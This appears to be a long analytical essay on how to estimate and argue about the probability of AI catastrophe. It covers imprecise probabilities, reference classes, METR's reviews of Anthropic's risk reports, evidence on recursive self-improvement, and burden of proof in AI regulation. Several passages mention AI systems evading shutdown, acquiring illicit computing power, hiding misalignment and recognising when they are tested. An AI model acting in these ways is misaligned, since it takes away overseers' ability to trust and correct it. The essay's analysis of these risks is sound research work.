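A forecaster with thin evidence can also give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Philosophers call this imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a range to a committee in which each member assigns an exact probability. The committee believes only what all its members agree on.

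In an example the entry takes from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. Ranges of probabilities can also distinguish a well-supported 50% from an uninformed one. The probability of heads is exactly ½ for a coin known to be fair, but a range from 0 to 1 for a coin that may be bent.

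Freitas-Groff's reference classes put the chance of extinction by 2070 between 0.01% and 17%. A strict skeptic wouldn't accept those classes, but the range is a convenient illustration. It puts the chance of avoiding extinction between 83% and 99.99%. Survival is probable at every value in that range, but many values are below 99%, so optimists can't call survival almost certain if that means a chance of at least 99%. Pessimists also can't say that the risk of extinction is at least 1%, because the estimates go as low as 0.01%. The range covers only extinction, so an optimist who wants to rule out a permanent loss of control needs a separate argument.

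A skeptic who thinks nobody knows anything should give the probability of AI catastrophe as a range from 0 to 1, which supports neither "probably fine" nor "probably doomed". But that range makes learning impossible, even though it may look like the most modest position. The range can be pictured as a committee with a member at every probability between 0 and 1. If a finding is ten times as likely if AI is safe as if it is heading for catastrophe, the member who put catastrophe at 50% comes down to 9%, and the one at 99.99% comes down to 99.9%. But the member who started at 99.999% is now at 99.99%. The committee still has members at every level, so its range is still 0 to 1, and no amount of further evidence would change that.

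A slightly less modest skeptic, who starts with a range of 1% to 99%, can learn quickly. Three independent findings of this strength narrow that range to about 0.001% to 9%.

Philosophers call the problem inertia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the statistician Peter Walley was untroubled by it, reasoning that someone who begins with nothing should expect to end with nothing. Others conclude that a range from 0% to 100% is never a reasonable belief. But a skeptic who narrows the range to 1% to 99% before seeing any evidence must be relying on something other than evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this as a dilemma for people who think beliefs should reflect evidence alone, since they seem to either stay stuck at the full range or break their own rule. This is awkward for skeptics who dismiss forecasts of doom as mere judgment, because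 they too must begin with some judgment if they want research on AI risk to be able to change their minds.

### Being unsure whether AI is unique

A person may also be unsure whether AI lacks precedents at all. Imagine an optimist who gives a 90% chance to AI being an ordinary technology, with a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance to its being something new. If the risk is 10% in the second case, the total is

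0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. That is a hundred times the risk from an ordinary technology, though the optimist is fairly confident that AI is one.

The 10% risk was a guess, and a reference class skeptic would say that nobody knows the risk from something new. If it could be anything from 0 to 1, the total lies between

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.00009

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1

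or between 0.009% and 10%. The optimist can still say that AI will probably be fine, and can reject any forecast of doom above about 10%. But the optimist can't say that the risk is below 1%.

The width of this range equals the chance that AI is something new. At 50%, the total risk could be anywhere from 0.005% to about 50%, and at 100%, anywhere from 0% to 100%. Optimists who use reference class skepticism against forecasts of doom therefore weaken their own case. The more they insist that AI has no precedent, the less they can rely on ordinary technologies, which were their best evidence of safety. Calling AI unprecedented doesn't give pessimists a high estimate either, because the bottom of the range falls to zero as the top rises.

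### Starting from different concepts

All these methods assume that two careful people with the same evidence could at least agree on a range. A 2026 post, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that they might not, even if both reasoned perfectly. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks all give roughly the same figure on the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, because further measurements of its orbit, as with YR4, make astronomers' estimates converge whatever they believed at the start.

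A year without an AI catastrophe is what someone would expect if AI is safe, and also if AI is dangerous but not yet powerful enough to do much harm. When two theories predict the same record equally well, the record favors neither, and people are left with the odds they began with.

The post traces those starting odds to the concepts people think with. Its examples are Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has compared building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent forecaster of doom who answered with a parable about an approaching asteroid. A standard rule in the mathematics of induction favors short theories by halving a theory's starting probability for every extra bit (binary digit) needed to write it down. But a theory's length depends on the language it is written in. A theory in which AI deceives its makers is shorter in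 a language that already has words for deceptive machines.

A difference of a few bits is enough to change the risk estimate. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90% under a high-risk theory and 1% under a low-risk theory. People using a language in which the high-risk theory is ten bits shorter than the other would favor it by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to one, and put the risk at about 90%. People using a language in which it is ten bits longer would put the risk at about 1%.

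New evidence may even move the two groups' estimates further apart. If a new model finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software, one group may raise its estimate of the risk because it thinks developers are losing control of the technology, while the other may lower its estimate because it expects the warning to finally make regulators act.

Most definitions of existential catastrophe include the word "permanent". Nobody can confirm that a loss is permanent by watching for a limited time, because people might always recover later. Forecasters therefore have to choose a practical test of permanence, and if two of them choose different tests, they are estimating the probabilities of different events.

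The post applies its argument to predictions of utopia as well as doom, so it doesn't favor optimists. But its claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave people's starting odds unchanged is true only for theories that don't date the disaster. A thousand safe years would refute a prediction of catastrophe within twenty years of the first superintelligent machine. The post also admits that its languages don't describe how anyone actually thinks, so while they show that ideal reasoners could disagree this much, they don't show that Bostrom and Yudkowsky do.

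As a remedy, it suggests that people with rival views agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on which way that event should move their estimates. One suggested event is an AI acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing power on its own. Hickman's AI-enabled attack on the US power grid passes at least part of this test, because it would make both the optimist and the pessimist more worried. The optimist gave it a 1% chance and the pessimist 80%, so an attack within an agreed period would be 80 times as likely on the pessimist's view as on the optimist's, and a period without one would be about five times as likely on the optimist's view.

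## Looking for evidence that needs no reference class

Without a record of comparable catastrophes to count, people can still test existing AI systems, check predictions whose dates have passed, and measure how fast the technology is changing. Some of this evidence favors optimists and some favors pessimists, but findings about this year's models may be a poor guide to those of 2030.

### Tests of existing models

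The best evidence for optimists concerns what current models can't do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Two months later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought it was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make models behave as intended. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

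A verdict based on limited ability doesn't need a record of past catastrophes. Write K for a model being capable enough to cause a catastrophe and, as before, C for the catastrophe. A model that isn't capable of causing one won't cause one, so

P(C) = P(K) × P(C if K) ≤ P(K)

If tests put P(K) at 1%, the risk from that model is at most 1%, even if we don't know whether the model would try to do harm or whether anyone could stop it. The only past cases this argument relies on are test runs, which evaluators can collect as many of as they like.

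But the limit rises with each more capable model. Once P(K) reaches 60%, we can conclude only that the risk is no higher than 60%. An optimist then needs evidence about P(C if K), which depends on the model's goals and the safeguards around it. METR found Anthropic's case weak on this point.

METR's other work in 2026 shows how quickly this can happen. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report, which drew on a small survey about how people used the model. Later evidence that the model couldn't do the research, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. In June, METR (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still believed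 that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed background trends and information from Anthropic to support that view.

By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic was less confident too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's document, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and its best task-based research tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models.

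Anthropic's report also offers evidence that could still apply once models are no longer so limited in capability. Anthropic argues that severe, hidden misalignment is very unlikely in its current models, partly because of experience with earlier ones. This argument from a clean record depends on the new models resembling the old ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that capabilities and propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) might change suddenly with scale.

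### Predictions of the normal technology view

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made some predictions that events could refute. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance plays a large part in both tasks and that people already do almost as well as anything could. Chess is different because a computer's speed gives it a huge advantage.

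These predictions bear on safety more directly than most of the essay's claims, because Narayanan and Kapoor's case for human control depends on AI not far surpassing people who use AI themselves. They think control would be even easier if worries about superhuman persuasion turned out to be unfounded.

In October 2025, superforecasters still forecast better than language models. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two on ForecastBench, which takes its questions from prediction markets and from regularly updated data such as economic statistics. Adjusted for question difficulty, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.081 and that of the best model, GPT-4.5, was 0.101 (lower is better). If the trend continued, the models would catch up around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

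Catching up with the superforecasters wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not pull clearly ahead. Many ForecastBench questions also have nothing to do with geopolitics. But if AI is still improving at the same rate when it reaches the superforecasters' level, it's hard to argue that people were already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as giving badly calibrated probabilities or running out of patience. If AI did better only because its probabilities were better calibrated, they could say that this didn't count, though governments and investors would presumably still prefer its forecasts.

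The evidence on persuasion is less favorable to them. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while either another person or an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into a particular answer. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders for succeeding. The model persuaded people more often than the humans did. When it argued for wrong answers, the quiz takers did worse and earned less.

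However, the human persuaders weren't trained, and the quiz takers had little to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized an earlier study in which an AI tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often give to charity anyway, so such a test doesn't show whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. The quiz is a better test because nobody wants to get an answer wrong. But someone unsure of an answer may reasonably trust a confident adviser, which is very different from a guard agreeing to unlock a door. The quiz study therefore counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it.

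The evidence so far fits their prediction of slow economic change. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the growth rates of the past two years.

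National productivity figures are an imprecise measure for this purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI was adding between about 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points to American labor productivity in 2024. An effect that small is hard to separate from other changes in the economy.

Slow adoption by ordinary businesses is weak evidence about catastrophe because both pessimists and optimists can explain it. The AI Futures Project made its argument about AI companies, governments and armed forces, and expected the sharpest change to come after AI took over AI research. If a pessimist and an optimist would both have given an 80% chance to modest productivity growth in 2026, seeing it should not change how much they disagree.

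### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Narayanan has said that the normal technology framework holds only until some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, so signs of one would make the history of electricity less relevant. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) accepts that AI might one day improve its own methods without limit, but predicts that its role in research will grow gradually.

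Google DeepMind's evidence fits that expectation. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities rose at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organizational investment.

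In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true if each advance is harder to find than the last, because a company may then need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace. AI would be a major cause of progress without producing any visible acceleration.

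In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published more dramatic figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the company's record of pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Each prediction is penalized by the same logarithmic rule as a human forecast, and the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average penalty over many tokens. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

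Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Nine months of progress at the new rate equals more than five years at the old one. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten.

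The acceleration could come from AI improving AI research, but it could also come from a company making up for lost time. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research done in the meantime, and then used computing power that was already available. Anthropic's figures lend this some support. Techkoll reports that METR found a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

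Two broader measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, combine results from many tests, and neither bends when OpenAI's loss does. In a note of December 5, three METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, for example to reason through a problem, as well as in how well they predict text. Better use of long outputs can raise test scores while the loss barely changes. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the related point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. According to Techkoll, Kaplan reported that this stage had brought Anthropic large gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

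Reinforcement learning may also explain some of the acceleration at Anthropic that METR attributed mostly to help from AI. nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous commenter, made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited automated AI researchers for that, because the models of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asked why this couldn't be the same improvement arriving later. If AI assistance had caused a further acceleration, the whole industry might be expected to have sped up twice, but each company seems to have sped up once.

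Whether acceleration appears also depends on the test. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, looked for acceleration on four measures and found it on all but one. The exception was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies haven't concentrated their recent training on such conditions, so part of the acceleration on the other measures may reflect what they chose to train for. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence behind its estimate had several plausible interpretations.

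So the evidence makes recursive self-improvement somewhat more likely than it seemed in 2025, but it doesn't show that it has begun. Even conclusive evidence would settle only part of the question. In the earlier example, a discontinuity had a 20% chance of happening and would bring a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the risk without one was 0.1%. If new evidence doubles the chance of a discontinuity to 40%, the total risk becomes

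0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.001 ≈ 0.04

or about 4%, up from 2%. The 10% hasn't changed, because a curve showing how well a model predicts code contains no information about whether people could control its successors.

### Who underestimated AI progress

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked about the near future, and in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts whose outcomes were known. Four of the questions concerned AI's results on standard tests of mathematics, academic knowledge and reading, and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

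Their worst forecasts were about the Olympiad. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

The four results do not show that the experts' higher estimates of extinction were also closer to the truth. Short-run accuracy in the tournament did not correlate with views of long-run risk, and all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Someone can also be right that AI will soon solve Olympiad problems and wrong about whether it will escape human control.

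The misses matter more for predicting when advanced AI will arrive. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that advanced AI would arrive by 2070, so a superforecaster who now accepts that AI is ahead of schedule should move toward the higher figure. That would raise the estimate about fourfold at most, and it would not change the superforecasters' belief that people would probably survive the arrival of advanced AI.

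The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would bear more directly on catastrophe. It brought together 22 people in two groups. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find the questions whose answers would change their forecasts the most.

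There is a limit to how much any such question can change a consistent forecaster's mind. Write Q for some alarming event, such as an AI evading its developer's attempts to shut it down. The chance of catastrophe if Q happens can't exceed the original chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of Q:

P(C if Q) ≤ P(C)/P(Q)

If the skeptics give Q a 10% chance, then seeing it happen can raise their estimate to at most

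0.0012/0.1 = 0.012

or 1.2%. To reach the concerned group's 20%, they must have given Q a chance of no more than 0.6%. The concerned group faces a similar limit in the other direction. If they too give Q a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, their estimate can fall no lower than

(0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.11

or 11%. Only an event that the skeptics consider almost impossible could persuade them, and only the absence of something that the concerned group strongly expects could reassure them very much. By 2030, forecasters may therefore know a good deal more about AI and still disagree about catastrophe by a factor of ten.

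### Extending the evidence to more capable models

Even the most impressive trend doesn't show what a more capable model will do. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki extrapolated from OpenAI's record and expected "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reached about 0.68 to 0.7. He didn't know what those capabilities would be and warned that companies might not be testing for them. He also expected the main methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable as models got better at recognizing when they were being trained or tested. If he is right, test results will become less trustworthy as models become able to do more harm.

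Even current models can be hard to compare. Davidmanheim, who posted the passage with a critique, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers their loss per token, so they would look closer than they are to any limit based on that measure. Correcting for token length would fix this, but nobody has an equivalent correction for how closely one model's motives resemble another's.

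In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but of what comes after that they write, "We do not know." They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted electricity or computers. They see no need to look further ahead yet, because they reject scenarios in which AI suddenly advances beyond human control. That is reasonable if progress stays gradual, but today's slow adoption doesn't guarantee that it will.

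Suppose that tests put the risk from a current model at 0.1%, and that there is a 90% chance the finding will carry over from each generation of models to the next. After five generations, the chance that it still applies is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. A forecaster who knows nothing about the risk if it no longer applies can say only that the total lies between about 0.06% and 41%. To justify the 90%, the forecaster could check how often earlier findings survived the arrival of a new model, but would still have to decide whether the next five generations will resemble the last five.

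## Deciding who bears the burden of proof

Evidence that leaves a risk anywhere between 0.06% and 41% won't settle an argument, so both sides often debate who has to prove their case. A burden of proof is a duty to supply evidence, together with a rule for what to believe or do if nobody supplies it.

### What to believe and what to do

Criminal courts separate belief from action. A juror who thinks the defendant is probably guilty but has a reasonable doubt must vote to acquit. The rule exists because people consider it worse to imprison an innocent person than to free a guilty one, and it isn't evidence that most defendants are innocent.

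A person can suspend judgment about AI risk for years, but a government can't. Companies keep building while it waits, so waiting has much the same effect as giving them permission.

Reference class skepticism makes it unusually important who bears the burden of proof. If no evidence could ever justify a probability of AI catastrophe, then requiring supporters of restrictions to justify one rules out restrictions, and requiring developers to justify one rules out development. An extreme skeptic therefore chooses the policy by assigning the burden. A moderate skeptic, who thinks the evidence is poor but could improve, can ask either side for proof without deciding the policy in advance.

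Arguments often shift from one kind of burden to the other. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters may overestimate the risk. For example, people already worried about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. In a footnote, they concede that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate it. They find those reasons less persuasive, but leave them out mainly because people use high estimates to justify restrictions, so "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric".

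Putting the burden of proof on one side is reasonable in a debate about restrictions, but it's a poor way to estimate the risk. Suppose forecasters say 3%, and that some biases have tripled their estimate while others have cut it to a third. Correcting only for the first group gives 1%, but correcting for both gives 3% again. Because the essay presents only one side's reasons, a reader may conclude that the risk is lower than forecasters say.

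Other people go from doubting a risk to opposing policies that address it. A draft executive order by President Trump, quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, dismissed California's AI law SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. But SB 53 is a disclosure and reporting law, and if nobody knows whether the suspicion is correct, that is a reason to collect information from the companies.

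Pessimists make the opposite mistake when they treat a lack of proof that AI is safe as proof that it is dangerous. A drug that hasn't finished its trials may be harmless.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe today's AI, predict its future and recommend how people should treat it, so readers can easily move from one claim to another without noticing. Someone can accept the prediction as the most likely outcome and still reject the recommendation, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

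### Proof from whoever restricts freedom

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reason for placing the burden of proof on people who want restrictions is that nobody can opt out of a law. A company must obey a ban on releasing its model even if it finds the forecast behind the ban unconvincing, whereas anyone can ignore published odds for the Kentucky Derby, so whoever publishes them doesn't owe an explanation. The harm from a ban would also fall mostly on the people and businesses that would have used the model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore appeal to the liberal principle against restricting people because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

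Under this rule, the burden depends on what someone wants the government to do, not on whether their forecast is high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if people in "some strange future world" demanded restrictions because the risk was low, their estimates would need the same scrutiny. They also ask for less justification when less is at stake, such as when a government uses forecasts to prepare for economic disruption.

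Recent events give this position some support. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control law. Anthropic responded by blocking the models for everyone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had given no public explanation, so the people who lost access had no argument to dispute.

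Restrictions can also cause deaths, and a regulator who looks only at the danger of acting will find almost any delay worthwhile. The journal American Affairs gives the example of American drug regulators, who assessed the safety of the Covid-19 vaccine without counting the people who would die while they delayed it.

### Proof from whoever imposes the risk

Governments already put the burden of proof on the makers of some dangerous products. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first show that it is safe and effective. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, and nobody has to prove it is harmful. The operator of a nuclear power station likewise needs a license before starting the reactor.

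This arrangement makes sense because the company knows its product best, can pay for the tests and will keep the profits, while the people in danger may have no say. In *Expert Comment*, a piece for the University of Oxford, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) add a reason specific to AI, that the companies themselves warn of existential risks. They think the public should demand more from such companies than promises of economic growth.

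In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which applies this rule to AI far more capable than people. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the AI under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. It has more than 71,000 signatures, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the early signatories. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organizers' own polling found that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

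A person could sign the statement while believing that superintelligent AI would probably be safe. Signing commits them only to the view that developers should have to show that it is safe first.

The reference class problem weakens the comparison with drugs, though. A drug company can meet its burden by testing the drug on thousands of patients, who then serve as a reference class for later ones. Nobody can test a superintelligent machine on thousands of worlds. Developers could satisfy the statement only with some other kind of evidence, such as a well-tested theory of how to control machines more capable than people. If no such evidence is possible, the prohibition is permanent, although the statement presents it as temporary.

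### Turning the liberal principle around

The same question applies to developers. May a company expose people to danger because of a belief about safety that reasonable people can reject? The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* similarly complains that AI companies are proceeding "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent".

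Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their principle is about the state, which, unlike a company, can punish people who disobey it. But the state also decides what companies may do to other people. When it allows a dangerous activity, it relies on a belief about the level of danger, and the people at risk can ask for a justification too.

They could also point out that a ban certainly takes away freedom, while a risk may never hurt anyone. That doesn't make it acceptable to impose the risk. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the other people on the road.

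Drunk driving, however, has a reference class. Police have seen what happens when people drive drunk, so a driver can't reasonably deny that it is dangerous. A skeptic may say that the law should wait for a similar record before it restricts AI, but governments don't always wait. American law required operators of the first commercial nuclear reactors to have licenses, even though those reactors had almost no accident record.

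A more serious difficulty is that almost everything people do puts others at some risk. If people could never expose others to a risk that a reasonable person might object to, they couldn't drive even when sober. The reversed principle therefore needs an exception for small risks, but reference class skeptics say that nobody knows whether the risk from AI is small.

Developers also reply that refusing to build AI harms people too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that not building it would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He also says that building it too fast is reckless, and wants companies to slow down. His reply has force, but reasonable people can reject his forecast about diseases as easily as a forecast of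 doom.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) objected to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depends heavily on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, so people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. On this view, developers could have to show the public that they worked carefully without having to prove that all AI is safe. But careful work is enough only if someone knows which precautions would be adequate for a machine more capable than its makers.

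Applied to both sides, the liberal principle forbids both restricting AI because of a disputed belief that it is dangerous and building AI because of a disputed belief that it is safe. A government that follows one prohibition will break the other. To justify treating the two cases differently, Narayanan and Kapoor need a further premise, for instance that it is worse for a state to coerce people than to let a company endanger them. That premise is plausible for ordinary risks, since victims can sue afterward and legislators can change the law, but much less plausible for extinction.

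### Proof from whoever makes the extraordinary claim

A third approach ignores policy and puts the burden on whoever makes the more surprising claim. In his 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky tried to calculate how heavy that burden is. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose staff had written several of the studies he used. He was considering when transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, would arrive, not how likely it was to cause a catastrophe.

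Karnofsky noticed that many people first react to such forecasts by dismissing them as too wild to believe. He thought this reaction usually depends on a simple comparison that makes the claim look unlikely. When a founder says a startup will be the next Google, we think of all the other startups whose founders said the same. The comparison gives a starting probability, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to move from that probability to the one claimed.

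One study he cites estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive using little more than how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had made and the fact that they hadn't succeeded. We can compare its results with Karnofsky's own forecasts by turning each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and dividing his odds by the study's. For 2100, his odds are 2 and the study's are 0.25, so the evidence has to be

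2/0.25 = 8

times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by 2100 as if it won't.

| Arrival by | Starting estimate | Karnofsky's forecast | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | at least 1.3 times |
| 2060 | 13% | about 50% | 6.7 times |
| 2100 | 20% | about 67% | 8 times |

These are modest burdens, which is why Karnofsky concluded that forecasts of transformative AI don't need overwhelming support. (The study's definition of AI is slightly different from his, so the comparison is rough.)

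Other comparisons make the burden much heavier. Karnofsky also thought there was a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. Humanity's past and future may include 100,000 centuries, and only one of them can be the most important. To get from one in 100,000 to even 15%, someone would need evidence that is about 18,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Karnofsky replied that this century is plainly unusual, because the economy and science have advanced so fast lately. He thought one in 1,000 was a fairer starting point, which lowers the 18,000 to about 180. AI could also transform the world without making this the most important century, so a forecaster of transformative AI doesn't have to meet that burden.

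He answered two other common objections in the same way. The first is that the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries, but over all of history growth has mostly accelerated. The second is that experts have repeatedly predicted advanced AI and been wrong, but the study he cites found only one period, from 1956 to 1973, when experts were clearly too optimistic about human-level AI.

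Each of these starting points comes from a reference class, whether of centuries, years of research or past predictions. Calling a claim extraordinary means saying that such things rarely happen, which requires a set of cases where they could have happened. Someone who thinks AI has no reference class therefore can't dismiss a forecast of doom as extraordinary. The claim that people will keep control of machines far more capable than themselves is no more ordinary than that forecast, since nobody has ever done that either.

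Karnofsky distrusted rules that reject every wild claim unless the evidence is overwhelming. Some people presumably live in the most important century, and such a rule would reliably convince them that they don't. In *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), an email Cowen published on Marginal Revolution, Karnofsky added that he could find almost no specific arguments for transformative AI arriving after 2100. His critics had mostly argued that his forecasts needed more proof, and offered little for their own.

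### No default for either side

In a comment on the 2024 essay, Englander said that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible. This suggests that neither side should win by default when the evidence can't settle the question.

Englander's test is stricter than it sounds because a government has to consider its whole set of policies, including the ones it left out. Suppose a government pays for better hospital computer security. The money is well spent even if AI never poses an existential risk, so the policy passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test. It may also help if the risk is high, but a government that did nothing else would then be badly unprepared.

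Assigning the burden of proof to neither side is attractive because nobody can then win just by pointing out gaps in the other side's case. But governments still have to choose a policy when neither side convinces them. If they do nothing, companies carry on building AI, so opponents of restrictions win by default. Refusing to assign a burden therefore works only with some other rule for making decisions without good probabilities, such as a version of the precautionary principle.

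### Thompson and "extraordinary" regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor revised their position in 2026 after the journalist Derek Thompson challenged it in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson agreed that AI's effects on the economy had been normal so far, but he was more worried about safety because AI develops abilities that its makers don't expect. He thought this could justify "extraordinary" regulations that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

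Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Thompson had not defined the word. They proposed three signs that an intervention is extraordinary:

- It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose model a criminal might misuse.
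- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example by emergency declaration.

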